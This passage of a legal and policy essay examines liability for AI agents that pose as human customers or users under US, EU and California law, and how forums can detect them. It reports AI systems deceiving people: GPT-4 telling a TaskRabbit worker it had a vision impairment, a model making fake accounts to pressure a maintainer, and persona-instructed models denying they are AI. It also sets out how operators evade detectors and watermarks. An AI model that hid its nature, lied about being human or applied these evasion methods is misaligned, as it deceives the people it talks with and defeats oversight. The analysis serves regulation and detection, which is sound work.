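| Marketing agency | Liable for directing endorsements without disclosure, and for claims it knew or should have known were deceptive | No duty unless it counts as a provider |
| Company that rents out the agent | Not named, though perhaps a "similar" intermediary | Provider, so it must build the notice in |
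| Model company | Not named | No duty, but encouragement to help |
| Forum | Not covered as a mere host | No duty, but encouragement to keep labels |

The two systems start at opposite ends of the chain. The FTC begins with whoever profits from the advertisement and works towards the technology, while the AI Act begins with whoever built the technology and mostly stops there. The Commission's example of a company outside the Act's definition of a deployer is an advertiser that commissions a campaign without deciding whether or how the agency uses AI. Under the Endorsement Guides the same advertiser would be the first to hear from the FTC. (European consumer law would still reach it, because the agency acts on a trader's behalf.)

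American courts have held intermediaries liable for fake customers. LeadClick ran a network of marketers who promoted diet products for a company called LeanSpa. Some of them built imitation news sites where a fake reporter claimed to have tried the products and invented readers praised them in the comments. In *FTC v. LeadClick Media* (2016), the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit held LeadClick liable for $11.9 million because it knew about the deception, took part in it and had the authority to control it. Section 230 didn't protect LeadClick, because it had helped to develop the content. An agency that can read its AI agent's posts and change the agent's instructions has at least as much authority as LeadClick had.

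The FTC expects advertisers to tell their endorsers to be truthful and disclose connections, monitor whether they do, and act when they don't. With human endorsers, this is a matter of reasonable effort, since no company can watch everything that 200 influencers say on camera. Software agents take less effort to supervise, because the instruction is a few lines of text and the maker or its agency can keep a copy of every post and have another program search the copies for claims such as "I bought mine in March". The standard for adequate monitoring should therefore be stricter for agents than for influencers, though the FTC has not yet said so.

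### Gaps between provider and deployer

Article 50(1) places its duty on providers, which leaves a gap when a deployer tells an agent to hide what it is. Suppose the rented agent introduces itself as AI by default, and the marketing agency adds the instruction "never mention that you are an AI". The agency gave the dishonest order, but as a deployer it owes nothing under Article 50(1). The software company, as the provider, may be in breach instead, because the Commission requires providers to keep people informed for as long as the system is in use, whoever uses it. A provider therefore takes a considerable risk if it lets customers switch the notice off.

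The agency might become a provider if it changes the system enough and puts it into service under its own name. The Commission gives new training data as an example of such a change. One line of instructions is probably too small a change to count.

The words "under its own name or trademark" cause a second difficulty. A headset maker that builds its own agent and calls it "Emma from the sales team" on its own website is plainly a provider. If it has the same agent pose as a retired pilot in a forum, it can argue that it never put the system into service under its own name. On that reading, the Act would not cover the dishonest deployment. A court would probably not let a company avoid a disclosure duty by using a false name, but it would have to interpret the wording loosely.

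The exemption for personal use is narrower than it sounds, because the Commission treats any activity that brings regular economic benefit as professional. It would cover Robb's single keyboard but not a steady trade in review samples. The exemption would not change Meta's position as provider in either case.

Companies also try to assign responsibility by contract. Meta bought Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and its terms now make human users solely responsible for what their agents do or fail to do, according to *Meta Updates Moltbook Terms to Make Users Liable for AI Agent Actions*. Such a clause may decide who reimburses whom, but it doesn't bind regulators or people who never agreed to it.

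### When nobody told the agent to hide

The headset agent told to "raise sales" is the hardest case for any of these rules, because it decided by itself to pose as a customer. Models have done similar things in tests. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) describes a test in which the model asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, to solve a puzzle meant to keep bots out. When the worker asked whether he was talking to a robot, the model answered that it had a vision impairment. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, a model made fake accounts to pressure a software maintainer.

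The headset maker's liability depends on what state of mind the rule requires. Section 5, the EU directive's ban on posing as a consumer, and Article 50(1) require none, so they apply even if the maker had no idea what its agent was doing.

Other rules apply to those who "knew or should have known". The Endorsement Guides hold an advertising agency to this standard when its AI agent makes false claims about a product. The agency's liability depends on what a careful agency would have checked, and after several years of published examples it can hardly claim that nobody could have expected an AI agent to invent a customer.

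The BOT Act and the proposed federal bill against stealth bots both require actual intent, so a maker who didn't intend the deception has a real defence. The agent's own "intention" doesn't substitute for the maker's, because an agent has no legal personality and the law has no established way to attribute software's state of mind to a company. Employers are liable for their employees' fraud partly because an employee is a person who can intend to deceive.

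Singapore's highest court has tried one alternative, which is to look at the programmer. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a trading program had sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate after the exchange's own systems malfunctioned. Whether the sales stood depended partly on what the seller had known, but no human had been involved when they went through, so the majority examined what the programmer knew and intended when he wrote the program. It relied on the program being deterministic, meaning that it would always respond to the same inputs in the same way and did only what its author had set down. That reasoning is harder to apply when someone tells an agent to "raise sales" and the agent poses as a retired pilot who bought a headset in March, because the person giving the instruction didn't specify that persona.

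A prosecutor would do better to look at what the maker did after learning of the pilot persona. If a forum moderator complains to the maker in May and the maker leaves the agent running unchanged, it is deliberately allowing the posts in June, which was not true of those in April. The same applies to a company that finds the persona through its own monitoring and decides not to interfere because sales are good.

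A rule that depends on intent gives companies a reason not to monitor their agents, because the safest course is to give a vague instruction and never read the results. The FTC asks advertisers to do the opposite. But if intent didn't matter at all, a hobbyist whose joke account failed to identify itself could face the same penalty as a fraudster. The FTC's 2024 rule on reviews takes a better approach to businesses that create fake reviews, in which penalties depend on what the business knew but refunds don't.

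### California's ban on blaming the machine

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing in private lawsuits that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law covers everyone who handled the technology, from the model company to the agency, including hobbyists.

AB 316 creates no new right to sue. If a woman in Sacramento pays $180 for the headset after reading the pilot's post and finds that it hurts after an hour, she still has to identify a law or a duty of care that the maker broke. She must also show that the account was the maker's, that the post was false, that she relied on it, and that she lost money as a result. The maker can no longer defend itself by saying that its agent made up the purchase without being told to. But the law expressly allows evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of others,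 so the maker can still argue that she would have bought the headset anyway, that it could not have foreseen the harm, or that a faulty update from the software company was to blame.

Defendants cannot use the excuse that an agent acted on its own, but in a negligence case they can argue that its action was not foreseeable, which can give them much of the same protection. This argument gets weaker each time a developer publishes another example of an agent doing something similar.

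A similar ambiguity arises when a claim requires intent. The maker would argue that it had no intent to deceive, so the claimant's case lacks a required element, and AB 316 doesn't supply it. The claimant would reply that this is the forbidden defence under another name. Judging by the text, I think the maker probably has the better argument, because denying an intent to deceive is different from denying that one caused the harm.

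The EU has no exact counterpart. The European Commission withdrew its proposal for a directive on AI liability in 2025. A new directive on defective products treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Claimants under it don't have to prove fault, but it compensates only for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, which excludes a disappointing headset or a wasted drive. The man who spent a winter confiding in Marta is closer to having a claim, because the directive covers medically recognized damage to psychological health. However, it normally wouldn't apply to a hobbyist who supplies software outside any commercial activity.

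### The company that sells the tool

Companies that sell software others use to deceive are further removed from the deception. The FTC tested their liability in its case against Rytr, whose AI writing assistant offered "Testimonial & Review" as one of its tasks. According to the FTC's complaint of September 2024, subscribers could enter a few words and get a review full of details they had never supplied. Some subscribers generated tens of thousands of reviews. The FTC argued, as it had against Devumi, which sold followers, that Rytr gave its customers the means to deceive. It also called Rytr's service unfair. In December 2024 a final order barred Rytr from selling any service dedicated to, or promoted for, generating reviews or testimonials.

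Commissioners Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak had dissented from the FTC's order against Rytr, objecting that the complaint identified no fake review that anybody had posted and that a tool for drafting reviews has honest uses. Ferguson became chairman in January 2025. That July, the White House's AI Action Plan called for a review of FTC orders that unduly burden AI innovation. In December 2025, the agency set the Rytr order aside, concluding that the complaint had not met the legal requirements for a violation.

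The dissenters were right that the case differs from Devumi. Hardly anyone has an honest use for 10,000 fake followers, but a customer who bought the dog shampoo may want help writing three sentences about it. The dissenters' argument is weaker when the software invents details. If it adds that the dog stopped scratching within a week, an honest customer has to notice the claim and delete it, and a subscriber who generates tens of thousands of reviews presumably deletes few such claims.

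No court ruled on the Rytr case, so a later FTC could revive the theory. For now, a company that sells general-purpose agents faces little risk from it. Muse can pose as a customer, but a person can do the same by telephone, and regulators don't charge the telephone company for that. A seller that advertised agents to pose as loyal customers would be in Devumi's position, because it would be selling the deception itself. Even the reasoning of the Rytr dissents leaves room for a case against a supplier that knows its product is meant to deceive.

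### Models that anyone can download

There may also be no company to hold responsible when an agent runs on an open-weight model. Developers of these models publish the trained model itself, so anyone can download it and run it on their own computer. The developer keeps no log of what people do with it and can't turn a disclosure notice back on after someone has switched it off.

The AI Act has no exemption from Article 50(1) for open-source systems, but it distinguishes systems from their parts. The Commission says that Article 50 doesn't apply to models as such, nor to free and open-source components that are not AI systems in themselves. It only encourages the developers of these parts to help with disclosure. OpenClaw, for example, is an open-source agent that people connect to a model of their choice. Its developers could argue that it is only a component, because it can't infer anything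 until a model is connected. The model's developer could reply that the model can't send anybody a message on its own. If both are right, there is no provider until somebody connects the two.

That somebody may be the hobbyist with the headset agent, who would then owe the only duty in the chain despite being the person least likely to have read the AI Act. The Commission could close part of this gap by treating a ready-to-run agent as a system even if the user must supply the model. But a disclosure notice in open-source code is only a few lines, and a user who wants the agent to pass for a person will delete them. That user then becomes the person to pursue, if anyone can identify them.

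## How an undisclosed agent can be found

Someone has to detect a hidden agent before anyone can pursue its operator. Most detection methods show, at best, that software wrote a message, and they rarely show who paid for it.

### What readers notice

People are bad at picking out a well-instructed AI in conversation. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), interrogators chatted with a person and an AI at the same time for five minutes, then picked which one was human. They picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when its instructions described an introverted young person who uses slang, and 36% of the time without that persona. In 15-minute chats, they picked GPT-5 with the same persona 59% of the time. Interrogators who knew more about language models did no better.

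Most of the interrogators made small talk. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least useful, and interrogators were most accurate when they typed nonsense or commands such as "ignore all previous instructions". It isn't clear whether those tactics helped or whether sharper interrogators happened to choose them. Either way, a newcomer asking a friendly stranger which headset to buy is unlikely to try them.

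Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected Finnish speakers to do better, because models learn from far less Finnish than English. Of 36 judges, 17 picked the person, 16 picked ChatGPT 5.2 and 3 were too unsure to count either way. In individual rounds, judges who relied on slang, grammar or typing errors were wrong more often than right. With so few judges, the study can't rule out that Finns do a little better than chance, but it gives no reason to rely on slang to tell a person from a model.

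Longer threads and larger groups don't make AI much easier to spot. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), people who compared real Reddit threads with AI-written ones did little better than guessing once the threads reached 16 posts. In *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May*, Elmas (2026) studied a Reddit community that judges images and videos together. The community was right 72% of the time, but over a year its members became more likely to call real material AI-generated.

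In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026) mixed 17 people and 19 models in three-minute group chats and asked everyone to identify the humans. Participants sometimes mistook a model for a human. Operators can also remove some clues. An unusually long answer might look artificial, but Segersven and Henttonen told their model to match the length of the human's answer. Voices may reveal more. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), people classified spoken dialogues correctly 73% of the time, compared with 45% for AI judges.

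All these participants knew that software might be present. Members of an ordinary forum get no such warning, so they probably do worse.

### Classifiers and short posts

A classifier is software that looks for statistical differences between human and AI writing. The best classifiers now make few mistakes on long texts. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) found that leading AI models, used as detectors on whole documents, almost never mistook human writing for AI writing, though they did so more often on newer texts. One model, Sol, cost $27 per 1,000 documents, compared with $376 for the commercial detector Pangram.

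In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), the competing detectors Pangram and GPTZero classified 200 human texts and 200 AI texts, including Reddit posts, without error. But a detector that wrongly flags 1.5% of human texts would still have about a one in twenty chance of classifying 200 of them correctly. At that rate, checking one post from each of 2,000 human forum members would wrongly flag about 30 people.

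Short posts are harder to classify, since anyone might write "the newer one is lighter". Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025), in *When Detection Fails*, tested GPTZero on an even mix of human posts from X and posts by GPT-4o, and it was right about 95% of the time. After they trained GPT-4o further on 2,000 real posts, GPTZero's accuracy fell to 49%, no better than guessing. Such training cost between 3 cents and $26, depending on the model, and took three hours at most. Human readers did slightly better than GPTZero on the retrained model, at 54%. Even a detector trained on that model's output reached only 72%, and a moderator would not normally have such output to train on.

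Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, were more successful at detecting AI in one-sentence replies from X, Bluesky and Reddit. Their classifier still recognised 70–80% of the AI replies after they had tuned the models to sound human. But it too was trained on output from the models it was tested on, and most of those models were small.

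Free detectors are a poor substitute. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) found that, on Reddit comments, one worked reliably only on text from GPT-4o and another worked only on text from GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Commercial detectors can also contradict each other. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) reports that Pangram and GPTZero disagreed on 118 of 1,000 articles.

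### When most of the flagged accounts are people

Suppose the flight simulator forum has 10,000 accounts and AI agents run 2% of them. A detector that catches 95% of agents and wrongly flags 5% of people will flag 190 of the 200 agents. It will also flag 490 of the 9,800 people, so only 28% of the flagged accounts are agents. Catching every agent would raise that share only to 29%, while wrongly flagging 1% of people instead of 5% would raise it to 66%.

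| Share of accounts run by agents | Agents caught | People wrongly flagged | Flagged agents | Flagged people | Agents among flagged accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 95% | 5% | 190 | 490 | 28% |
| 2% | 100% | 5% | 200 | 490 | 29% |
| 2% | 95% | 1% | 190 | 98 | 66% |
| 2% | 50% | 0.1% | 100 | 10 | 91% |
| 0.2% | 95% | 5% | 19 | 499 | 4% |
| 20% | 95% | 5% | 1,900 | 400 | 83% |

For a moderator who wants to ban accounts, catching every agent barely helps if the detector also flags many people by mistake. A detector that misses half the agents but wrongly flags only one person in a thousand is far more useful. Vendors' accuracy figures can hide how often a detector wrongly flags people. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) found that the detector Originality.ai caught AI text well partly because it was biased towards labelling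 everything as AI.

The moderator also doesn't know how many agents there are. In the first row, the detector flags 680 accounts, but a detector that wrongly flags 6.8% of people would flag the same number in a forum with no agents.

Checking more posts per account can make false accusations more or less likely. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of human posts and its errors are random, a human member with 40 posts has a one in three chance of at least one flag. If the moderator acts only after five flags, the chance of wrongly acting against that member is below one in 10,000. But the errors probably aren't random, because people keep their writing habits from one post to the next. Someone whose usual style triggers the detector may have all 40 posts flagged.

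Detectors may be especially likely to mistake non-native writers for AI. Dawkins and colleagues warn that detectors can make more mistakes about people with different language skills. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) found that GPTZero and Pangram gave higher AI scores to texts with more academic vocabulary and more long words, although the correlations were modest, at about 0.3. A member who learned English from textbooks might well write "approximately" where a native speaker would write "roughly".

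People who edit with AI have a different problem, because software did produce some of their words. GPTZero and Pangram can label such texts "mixed". According to *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), both rarely gave human essays the plain "AI" label, but GPTZero's false positives rose tenfold when the researchers also counted "mixed" labels and accepted low-confidence results. A forum that allows AI for grammar but bans AI posts would have to tell AI-edited posts from AI-written ones. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) describes the same difficulty in academic reviewing.

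A false accusation harms a person far more than a correct one harms an operator, who can open another account. Someone who writes in Portuguese and posts the translation may, if falsely accused, lose years of posts and the trust of people she knows. To clear herself, she may have to show a stranger her drafts or her face, and she might not be able to take part in the forum without the translator.

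### A second test for the accounts already flagged

A moderator could run a second test on the 680 flagged accounts. If it had the same error rates as the first test, and its errors were independent of the first test's, about 181 agents and 25 people would still be flagged. Agents would then make up 88% of the flagged accounts.

The second test could be a set of questions. *Just Be Human* (Dgani, Geva and Goldstein, 2026) used puzzles that people tend to misjudge, such as how many committees of two a group of ten can form. The classifier had learned how people's answers differ as a group from those of software, so it didn't need the answers to be right or wrong.

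Dgani and colleagues compared 914 people with 12 models and a system built to impersonate survey respondents, using a classifier to tell people from machines. Given a random person and a random machine, the classifier would rank the machine as more machine-like about 99% of the time, even if it had not been trained on that model. It worked as well with three questions as with eleven.

These respondents were paid to take a survey, but a hobbyist might leave the forum rather than answer puzzles about committees. Once the questions are public, an operator can train an agent to make human mistakes. The operator can also answer the questions himself and then let the agent continue posting.

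### Asking the account what it is

The simplest test is to ask whether the other party is an AI. *Disclosure By Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) put 20 versions of this question to six models in text chats. With ordinary instructions, most of the models disclosed that they were AI nearly every time. When instructed to play a person, such as a 20-year-old called Jane, most did so less than half the time. When the instructions also forbade disclosure, every model disclosed less than 1.5% of the time. Adding "Always disclose you are AI when asked" at the start of the instructions raised the rate, but it stayed below 25%.

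*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) describes a similar test with a persona designed for romance scams. The researchers asked GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 five direct questions, 20 times each. In 300 attempts, no model admitted to being AI.

An agent can fail to disclose that it is an AI even when its operator hasn't told it to hide this. Diep (2025), in *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, asked sixteen open-weight models where their expertise came from and what its limits were, without asking directly whether they were AI. With neutral instructions, over 99% of the answers acknowledged being an AI. With a professional persona, only 36% did. For the neurosurgeon persona, adding "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" raised the rate from 22.7% to 66.6%, while a general instruction to prioritise honesty raised it only to 26.2%. So a company that gives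 its agent a human biography needs to tell it explicitly when to disclose that it is an AI. None of the models in these three studies is newer than 2025, and today's may behave differently.

An account that admits to being software is software, unless it is a person joking. A denial is weak evidence, because people deny being software and so do agents instructed to hide it.

An agent's false denial can still be useful in court, because "no, I'm a real person" is an express false statement and anyone can screenshot it. Papaya's denials badly harmed the company in the same way.

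### Timing, habits and linked accounts

Replies that come at all hours, or faster than anyone can type, can indicate that an account is run by software. But an operator can easily slow the replies down, as Jones and Bergen did by delaying each AI message according to its length. The operator can also limit replies to office hours and schedule breaks for holidays.

Games provide better evidence, because the server records every move. An agent that reacts in 40 milliseconds or takes exactly the same route through each level stands out, but one that plays cards at a human pace leaves much less evidence. Papaya's players suspected bots and complained, but only the company's own data could show how many there were.

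Links between accounts are often better evidence than anything a single account does. Dawkins and colleagues recommend looking at usernames, photos, posting frequency and groups of accounts that act together. A forum's owner can also compare registration dates, phone numbers and IP addresses. Twelve accounts that joined in the same week, mostly reply to one another and praise the same headset are suspicious even if every post reads naturally.

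This method works well against shills because fake customers are useful only if they agree with each other, and that agreement can be used to link their accounts. It can't show whether people or software run the accounts, but that hardly matters under the bans on posing as a consumer.

The method fails against a lone agent such as Marta. It can also wrongly link students who live in the same residence, or real fans who agreed in a group chat to defend their favourite brand. A careful operator can register accounts months apart and rent addresses from many households. Even so, Reddit's filters caught 21 of the 34 Zurich accounts.

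### Watermarks in text

A text watermark is a hidden pattern that the AI system adds as it writes. In one common design, a secret key splits the possible next words into two halves at each step, and the system favours one half. Anyone with the key can count how often a text uses the favoured words. Human writing uses them about half the time.

Suppose watermarked text uses a favoured word 70% of the time. A 200-word post would then contain about 140 favoured words, and fewer than one human post in ten million would reach that number by chance. A 20-word post would contain about 14, which nearly 6% of human posts would reach by chance. So on short forum posts, even a working watermark produces about as many false alarms as the detector in the base-rate example.

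Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable way and make a means of detection available. The European Commission doesn't apply this to very short outputs, such as single words. It also exempts live game content that isn't recorded, if marking isn't technically feasible and the players know the content is AI-generated. Grammar correction and translation don't need a mark either, so a watermark check could be less likely than a classifier to flag someone who used AI only for those tasks.

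An operator can remove most text watermarks by having another model rewrite the post, or can choose an open-weight model and switch the watermark off. Even a perfect watermark wouldn't identify the headset maker. To protect personal data, the Commission doesn't want marking and detection to process information about who created the content.

### Agents that identify themselves

Instead of searching for hidden agents, a forum could ask honest ones to prove who they are. Cryptographic signatures make this possible:

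1. The operator creates two matching keys, publishes one on its website and keeps the other secret.
2. The agent uses the secret key to sign each request it sends to the forum.
3. The forum fetches the public key and checks that the signature matches.

Web Bot Auth, a scheme that Cloudflare and others have developed for websites, has a bot sign its requests with a secret key. The proposed Stealth Bot Prohibition Act would let a bot identify itself in the user-agent string, a label that any program can copy. A signature is harder to fake because only the holder of the key can produce it.

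A cryptographic signature on a request proves which key holder sent it, but not that the post is true. Forum members can't see the signature unless the forum displays it as a label. An agent can avoid being identified this way by leaving its requests unsigned and logging in through an ordinary browser, as a person would.

Identity wallets could add information about the principal. The European Commission suggests that agents disclose their AI identity "to the extent feasible in a verifiable manner", and points in a footnote to the EU Digital Identity Wallets and the proposed European Business Wallets. These wallets store signed statements about their holders, called electronic attestations. In one attestation, an approved body could confirm that the headset maker exists. A second could state that the agent acts for the maker and may answer questions but not conclude sales. The forum would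 check the signatures and that nobody had revoked either attestation.

A statement of authority might have helped the man who drove half an hour for Matt Robb's keyboard. If it had shown that Muse could discuss the price but not agree a sale, he could have waited for Robb to confirm. But if it had only copied Robb's "Allow Always" setting, it would have confirmed a permission that Robb didn't realise he had given.

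A wallet that identifies JetlagJoe still doesn't show that he earns a commission on headsets. For now, a forum that wants agents to use wallets has to require them in its own rules.

### Proving that there is a person

A personhood credential puts the burden on people instead. It lets someone prove that they are a person, and only one person, without giving their name. The usual design has four steps:

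1. An issuer checks that the applicant is a real person who doesn't already have a credential, using a passport, for example, or an iris scan, as World ID does.
2. The issuer places a signed credential on the person's phone.
3. When the person joins a forum, the phone sends a mathematical proof that it holds a valid credential, without revealing which one.
4. The forum receives a code that is always the same for that person on that forum, so it can refuse a second account. Other forums receive different codes and can't match them up.

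Credential checks would work best against invented crowds. A seller who wants to fake 400 customers would need 400 people willing to lend their credentials. If each lender charged $20 a month, the credentials would cost $8,000 a month, while the posts might cost $80 a week. Some sellers would pay, but they would also run the risk that any of the 400 lenders could talk to a reporter.

It would also partly answer Lamo and Calo's worry about unmasking. Someone the state accuses of being a bot could show that a person holds the account without revealing their name, but could not show that they write the posts themselves.

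The credential's main weakness is that Dana can verify herself honestly and then let her agent play the tournament while she is at work. The operator could check her face before every match, but she could pass the check and leave. Watching her through a camera for the whole match might be acceptable for a $10,000 final, but hardly for a $6 card game.

A "verified human" badge could even make the deception worse, because readers who have learned to rely on it would trust a rented account with the badge more than they trust an unverified one today. Verification also burdens everyone else. If agents run 2% of the accounts, the people who run the other 98% have to prove they are human, including people with no passport and people who won't let a company scan their eyes.

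### Finding the sponsor

Tests for machines can't detect a person who writes paid praise by hand, and a properly signed agent can still hide a commission. In past cases, the proof of a sponsor came from documents. The FTC had an email in the Sunday Riley case and the executives' own messages in the NGL case, and reporters had payment records in the Polymarket case.

An investigator would probably have to trace the headset agent through records held by several companies. The forum has the account's email and IP addresses. An IP address may identify the hosting company, which knows who pays for the server. The supplier of the AI model may have the agent's instructions, and the headset maker would struggle to explain an instruction like "recommend our headset". The marketing agency, if there is one, has a contract with the maker. These companies are unlikely to give their records to a forum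 owner who suspects an account, but a court or the FTC can demand them.

There is less evidence to trace if the maker runs an open-weight model on its own computers. There may be no outside supplier or payment to trace, which leaves the maker's files and employees as sources. Sometimes an operator carelessly leaves a public clue, such as a link with an affiliate code that identifies whose account earns the commission.

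Paid promotion is even harder to detect when the payment went to the company that supplied the model. A researcher could ask the model to recommend a headset 1,000 times and ask competing models the same question. If it named one brand in 60% of its answers and the others did so in 10%, the difference would need explaining. But the model might have learned the preference from many enthusiastic reviews, and only the contract or an insider could show that somebody had paid.

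Evidence about the sponsor can make it unnecessary to detect whether software wrote the posts. If an invoice shows that the headset maker paid for 400 fake customers, a regulator can prove that the company posed as consumers without finding out whether a person or a program wrote each post. Proof that software was used matters for AI-status rules such as Article 50(1), and the same invoice may help there because it might list model fees.

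### What forums, chats and games leave behind

| | Forum | Chat | Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| What other users can see | Months of posts, often public | Their own conversation | Names, moves and results, sometimes voices |
| What the operator can see | Internet addresses, devices and links between accounts | The same, plus messages unless the chat is encrypted | Every input and its timing |
| Most useful approach | Comparing accounts and their histories | Asking directly, or saying something odd | Analysing how the account plays |
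| Main obstacle | Short posts and cheap new accounts | Few outsiders see anything | The operator may be running the bots |

Forums are the easiest place for outsiders to investigate. A reader can compare an account's posts across threads and find contradictions, such as a self-described retired pilot who says in one thread that he stopped flying in 2019 and in another that he landed a plane in Denver last week. Agents that keep track of their false claims will rarely make that mistake, but their posts stay online, so anyone can check them again later with a better detector.

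In a private chat, the person the agent deceived is best placed to detect it. The man who confided in Marta has a winter's worth of messages and could ask her anything, but he has no reason to check whether she is an agent, and nobody else can check for him.

Game companies hold the most detailed evidence of undisclosed agents, but they also have the strongest motive to fill their own matches with them. A player sees an opponent's name, flag and score, but only the company can look up whether "Lukas" was a boy in Germany or an AI agent. If the company deletes its match records after 30 days, they may be gone before the first complaint reaches a regulator.

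## Why known breaches often go unpunished

The forum may have kept its records, and an invoice may show that the headset maker paid for the agent that posed as a satisfied customer. The maker will still go unpunished unless somebody with the power to punish it decides the case is worth pursuing, wins it and collects the penalty.

### Who can act, and what they can take

The FTC is the obvious agency to punish breaches in the United States, but the Supreme Court took away its most convenient way of getting money back for consumers. Section 13(b) of the FTC Act lets the agency ask a federal court for an injunction, and for decades courts also ordered refunds under it. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), a case over a $1.27 billion order against a payday lender, the justices held unanimously that the section does not authorize refunds. If a company has broken only the general ban on deception,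 the FTC must now obtain an administrative order before it can sue for refunds, and must then show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent.

A company that breaks one of the FTC's rules is easier to reach. The invented purchase in March is a false testimonial under the 2024 rule on reviews, so the FTC could ask a court for buyers' money straight away, and for civil penalties if the maker knew what it was doing. If the agent had only hidden a commission, the slower route might be all that remained. (There is a partial exception. In 2021 the FTC sent more than 700 companies a notice of endorsement practices that it had already found unlawful, and a recipient that knowingly does the same thing can face penalties.)

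On paper the maximum penalties are high.

| Who acts | Under what | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| FTC | The 2024 rule on reviews, or an earlier order against the same company | $53,088 per violation |
| California's attorney general | The BOT Act, through the state's Unfair Competition Law | $2,500 per violation |
| EU consumer authorities, in coordinated cross-border cases | The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Set by each country, at 4% of turnover in the countries concerned or more |
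| EU market surveillance authorities | Article 50 of the AI Act | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| UK Competition and Markets Authority | The 2024 consumer act | £300,000 or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

The American figure was still current in August 2026, according to the law firm KJK (2026). It is a maximum, and an article on Mondaq explains that courts consider culpability, past conduct and ability to pay when setting the actual amount. The Article 50 maximum, set out in William Fry's *Part 1*, differs for small and medium-sized companies, whose limit is the lower of the two amounts.

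California's BOT Act names no enforcer and sets no penalty of its own. ABTL's *A Lack of Closure on Bot Disclosure* (2019) pointed this out before the Act took effect, and argued that courts would probably not let private people sue under it, because nothing in its legislative history suggests that anyone intended them to. The $2,500 fine comes from the state's general unfair competition law, which lets the attorney general levy fines, according to Perkins Coie. A deceived buyer could still sue for fraud, or perhaps use a breach of the Act to support a claim under another consumer law. The failed bill AB 410 would have let district attorneys and city prosecutors bring cases too, according to the text in ETO AGORA's *California AB 410* (2025).

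Competitors can sue under the Lanham Act, as Skillz did, but consumers have to rely on state law. By May 2026, some consumers had filed class actions in Florida, California and Illinois over fake reviews.

National authorities do most of the enforcement of Article 50 in the EU. The European Commission's AI Office supervises the companies that supply general-purpose models and has a new power to fine them (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine is the same as for Article 50, €15 million or 3%, so the two powers are easy to confuse. In November 2025 the Commission proposed that the AI Office also supervise systems whose provider made the underlying model (Marcelin, 2026, *Enforcement of the AI Act*). Even under that proposal, a national authority would normally supervise a headset agent built on another company's model.

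### What regulators have done so far

The BOT Act has applied for more than seven years, and two searches found no cases brought under it. The searches could have missed a quiet settlement, but the result is consistent with how little California expected to spend on enforcement. A legislative committee estimated that enforcement would cost the state's Department of Justice tens of thousands of dollars, which ABTL took to mean less than one full-time lawyer a year.

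The FTC has used its review rule more, though it took 14 months to start. In December 2025 it sent warning letters to ten unnamed companies, its first public enforcement step under the rule, according to Inside Privacy. National Law Review's *Seeing Stars* (2026) counted two actual cases by mid-May 2026.

The FTC's case against TruHeight involved something closer to an AI agent than any of its other actions under the rule. TruHeight sold supplements that it said would make children taller. The FTC alleged that employees had written several thousand five-star reviews on the company's website, and that bots ran fake profiles that posted software-generated comments on its Facebook and Instagram pages. The agency treated those profiles as a breach of the rule. TruHeight and its two owners accepted a $4 million judgment, but they couldn't afford more than $750,000, so the FTC suspended the rest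 once they had paid that amount.

The other case is against Premium Home Service, a Chicago company. The FTC says the company created thousands of listings for home repair businesses that did not exist, and diluted real customers' one-star reviews with invented five-star ones. The Department of Justice filed the complaint on the FTC's behalf and asked for civil penalties. Minnesota's attorney general sued in state court the same day, according to GALA, a network of advertising lawyers.

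Three more cases followed in the autumn. The FTC sued Digital Forensics, a company that offered help to victims of sexual blackmail, over allegations that included deceptive reviews (Newsroom America). It also sued the operators of an alleged government impersonation scheme, again citing fake reviews (FTC, 2026). In November, the online retailer Shein agreed to pay $100 million to settle FTC allegations (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Shein to pay $100 million to settle Federal Trade Commission allegations*). Some of these cases may rest only on the general ban on deception, so only two cases and ten letters can be firmly counted under the rule.

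Each of the five cases involved more than fake reviews. TruHeight made health claims about children, Premium Home Service sent unlicensed technicians or nobody at all, and Shein allegedly misled people about delivery times and where its cotton came from. The cases since the warning letters suggest that the FTC doesn't use its limited resources to pursue review fraud for its own sake, although DLA Piper (2025) read the letters as a sign that it would. With so many worse sellers to pursue, it would be unusual for the agency to choose one that delivers a decent headset on time but promotes it through a made-up customer.

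A news search for investigations or fines under Article 50 found none. The duty had applied for only four months, so this is weak evidence about future enforcement. But *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that in September the Commission sent more than 30 companies its first formal requests for information under its new AI Act powers, and that these concerned safety, security and copyright.

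National authorities were slow to get ready. Every member state should have designated its authorities by August 2025, but in March 2026 the European Commission's list of national contact points covered only eight of the 27. The Commission has warned that it can take late countries to court, but that doesn't give a deceived forum member anyone to complain to in the meantime. The AI Office has opened a complaints tool for the public, but *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that it covers only matters under the office's exclusive authority.

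### The price of a five-dollar comment

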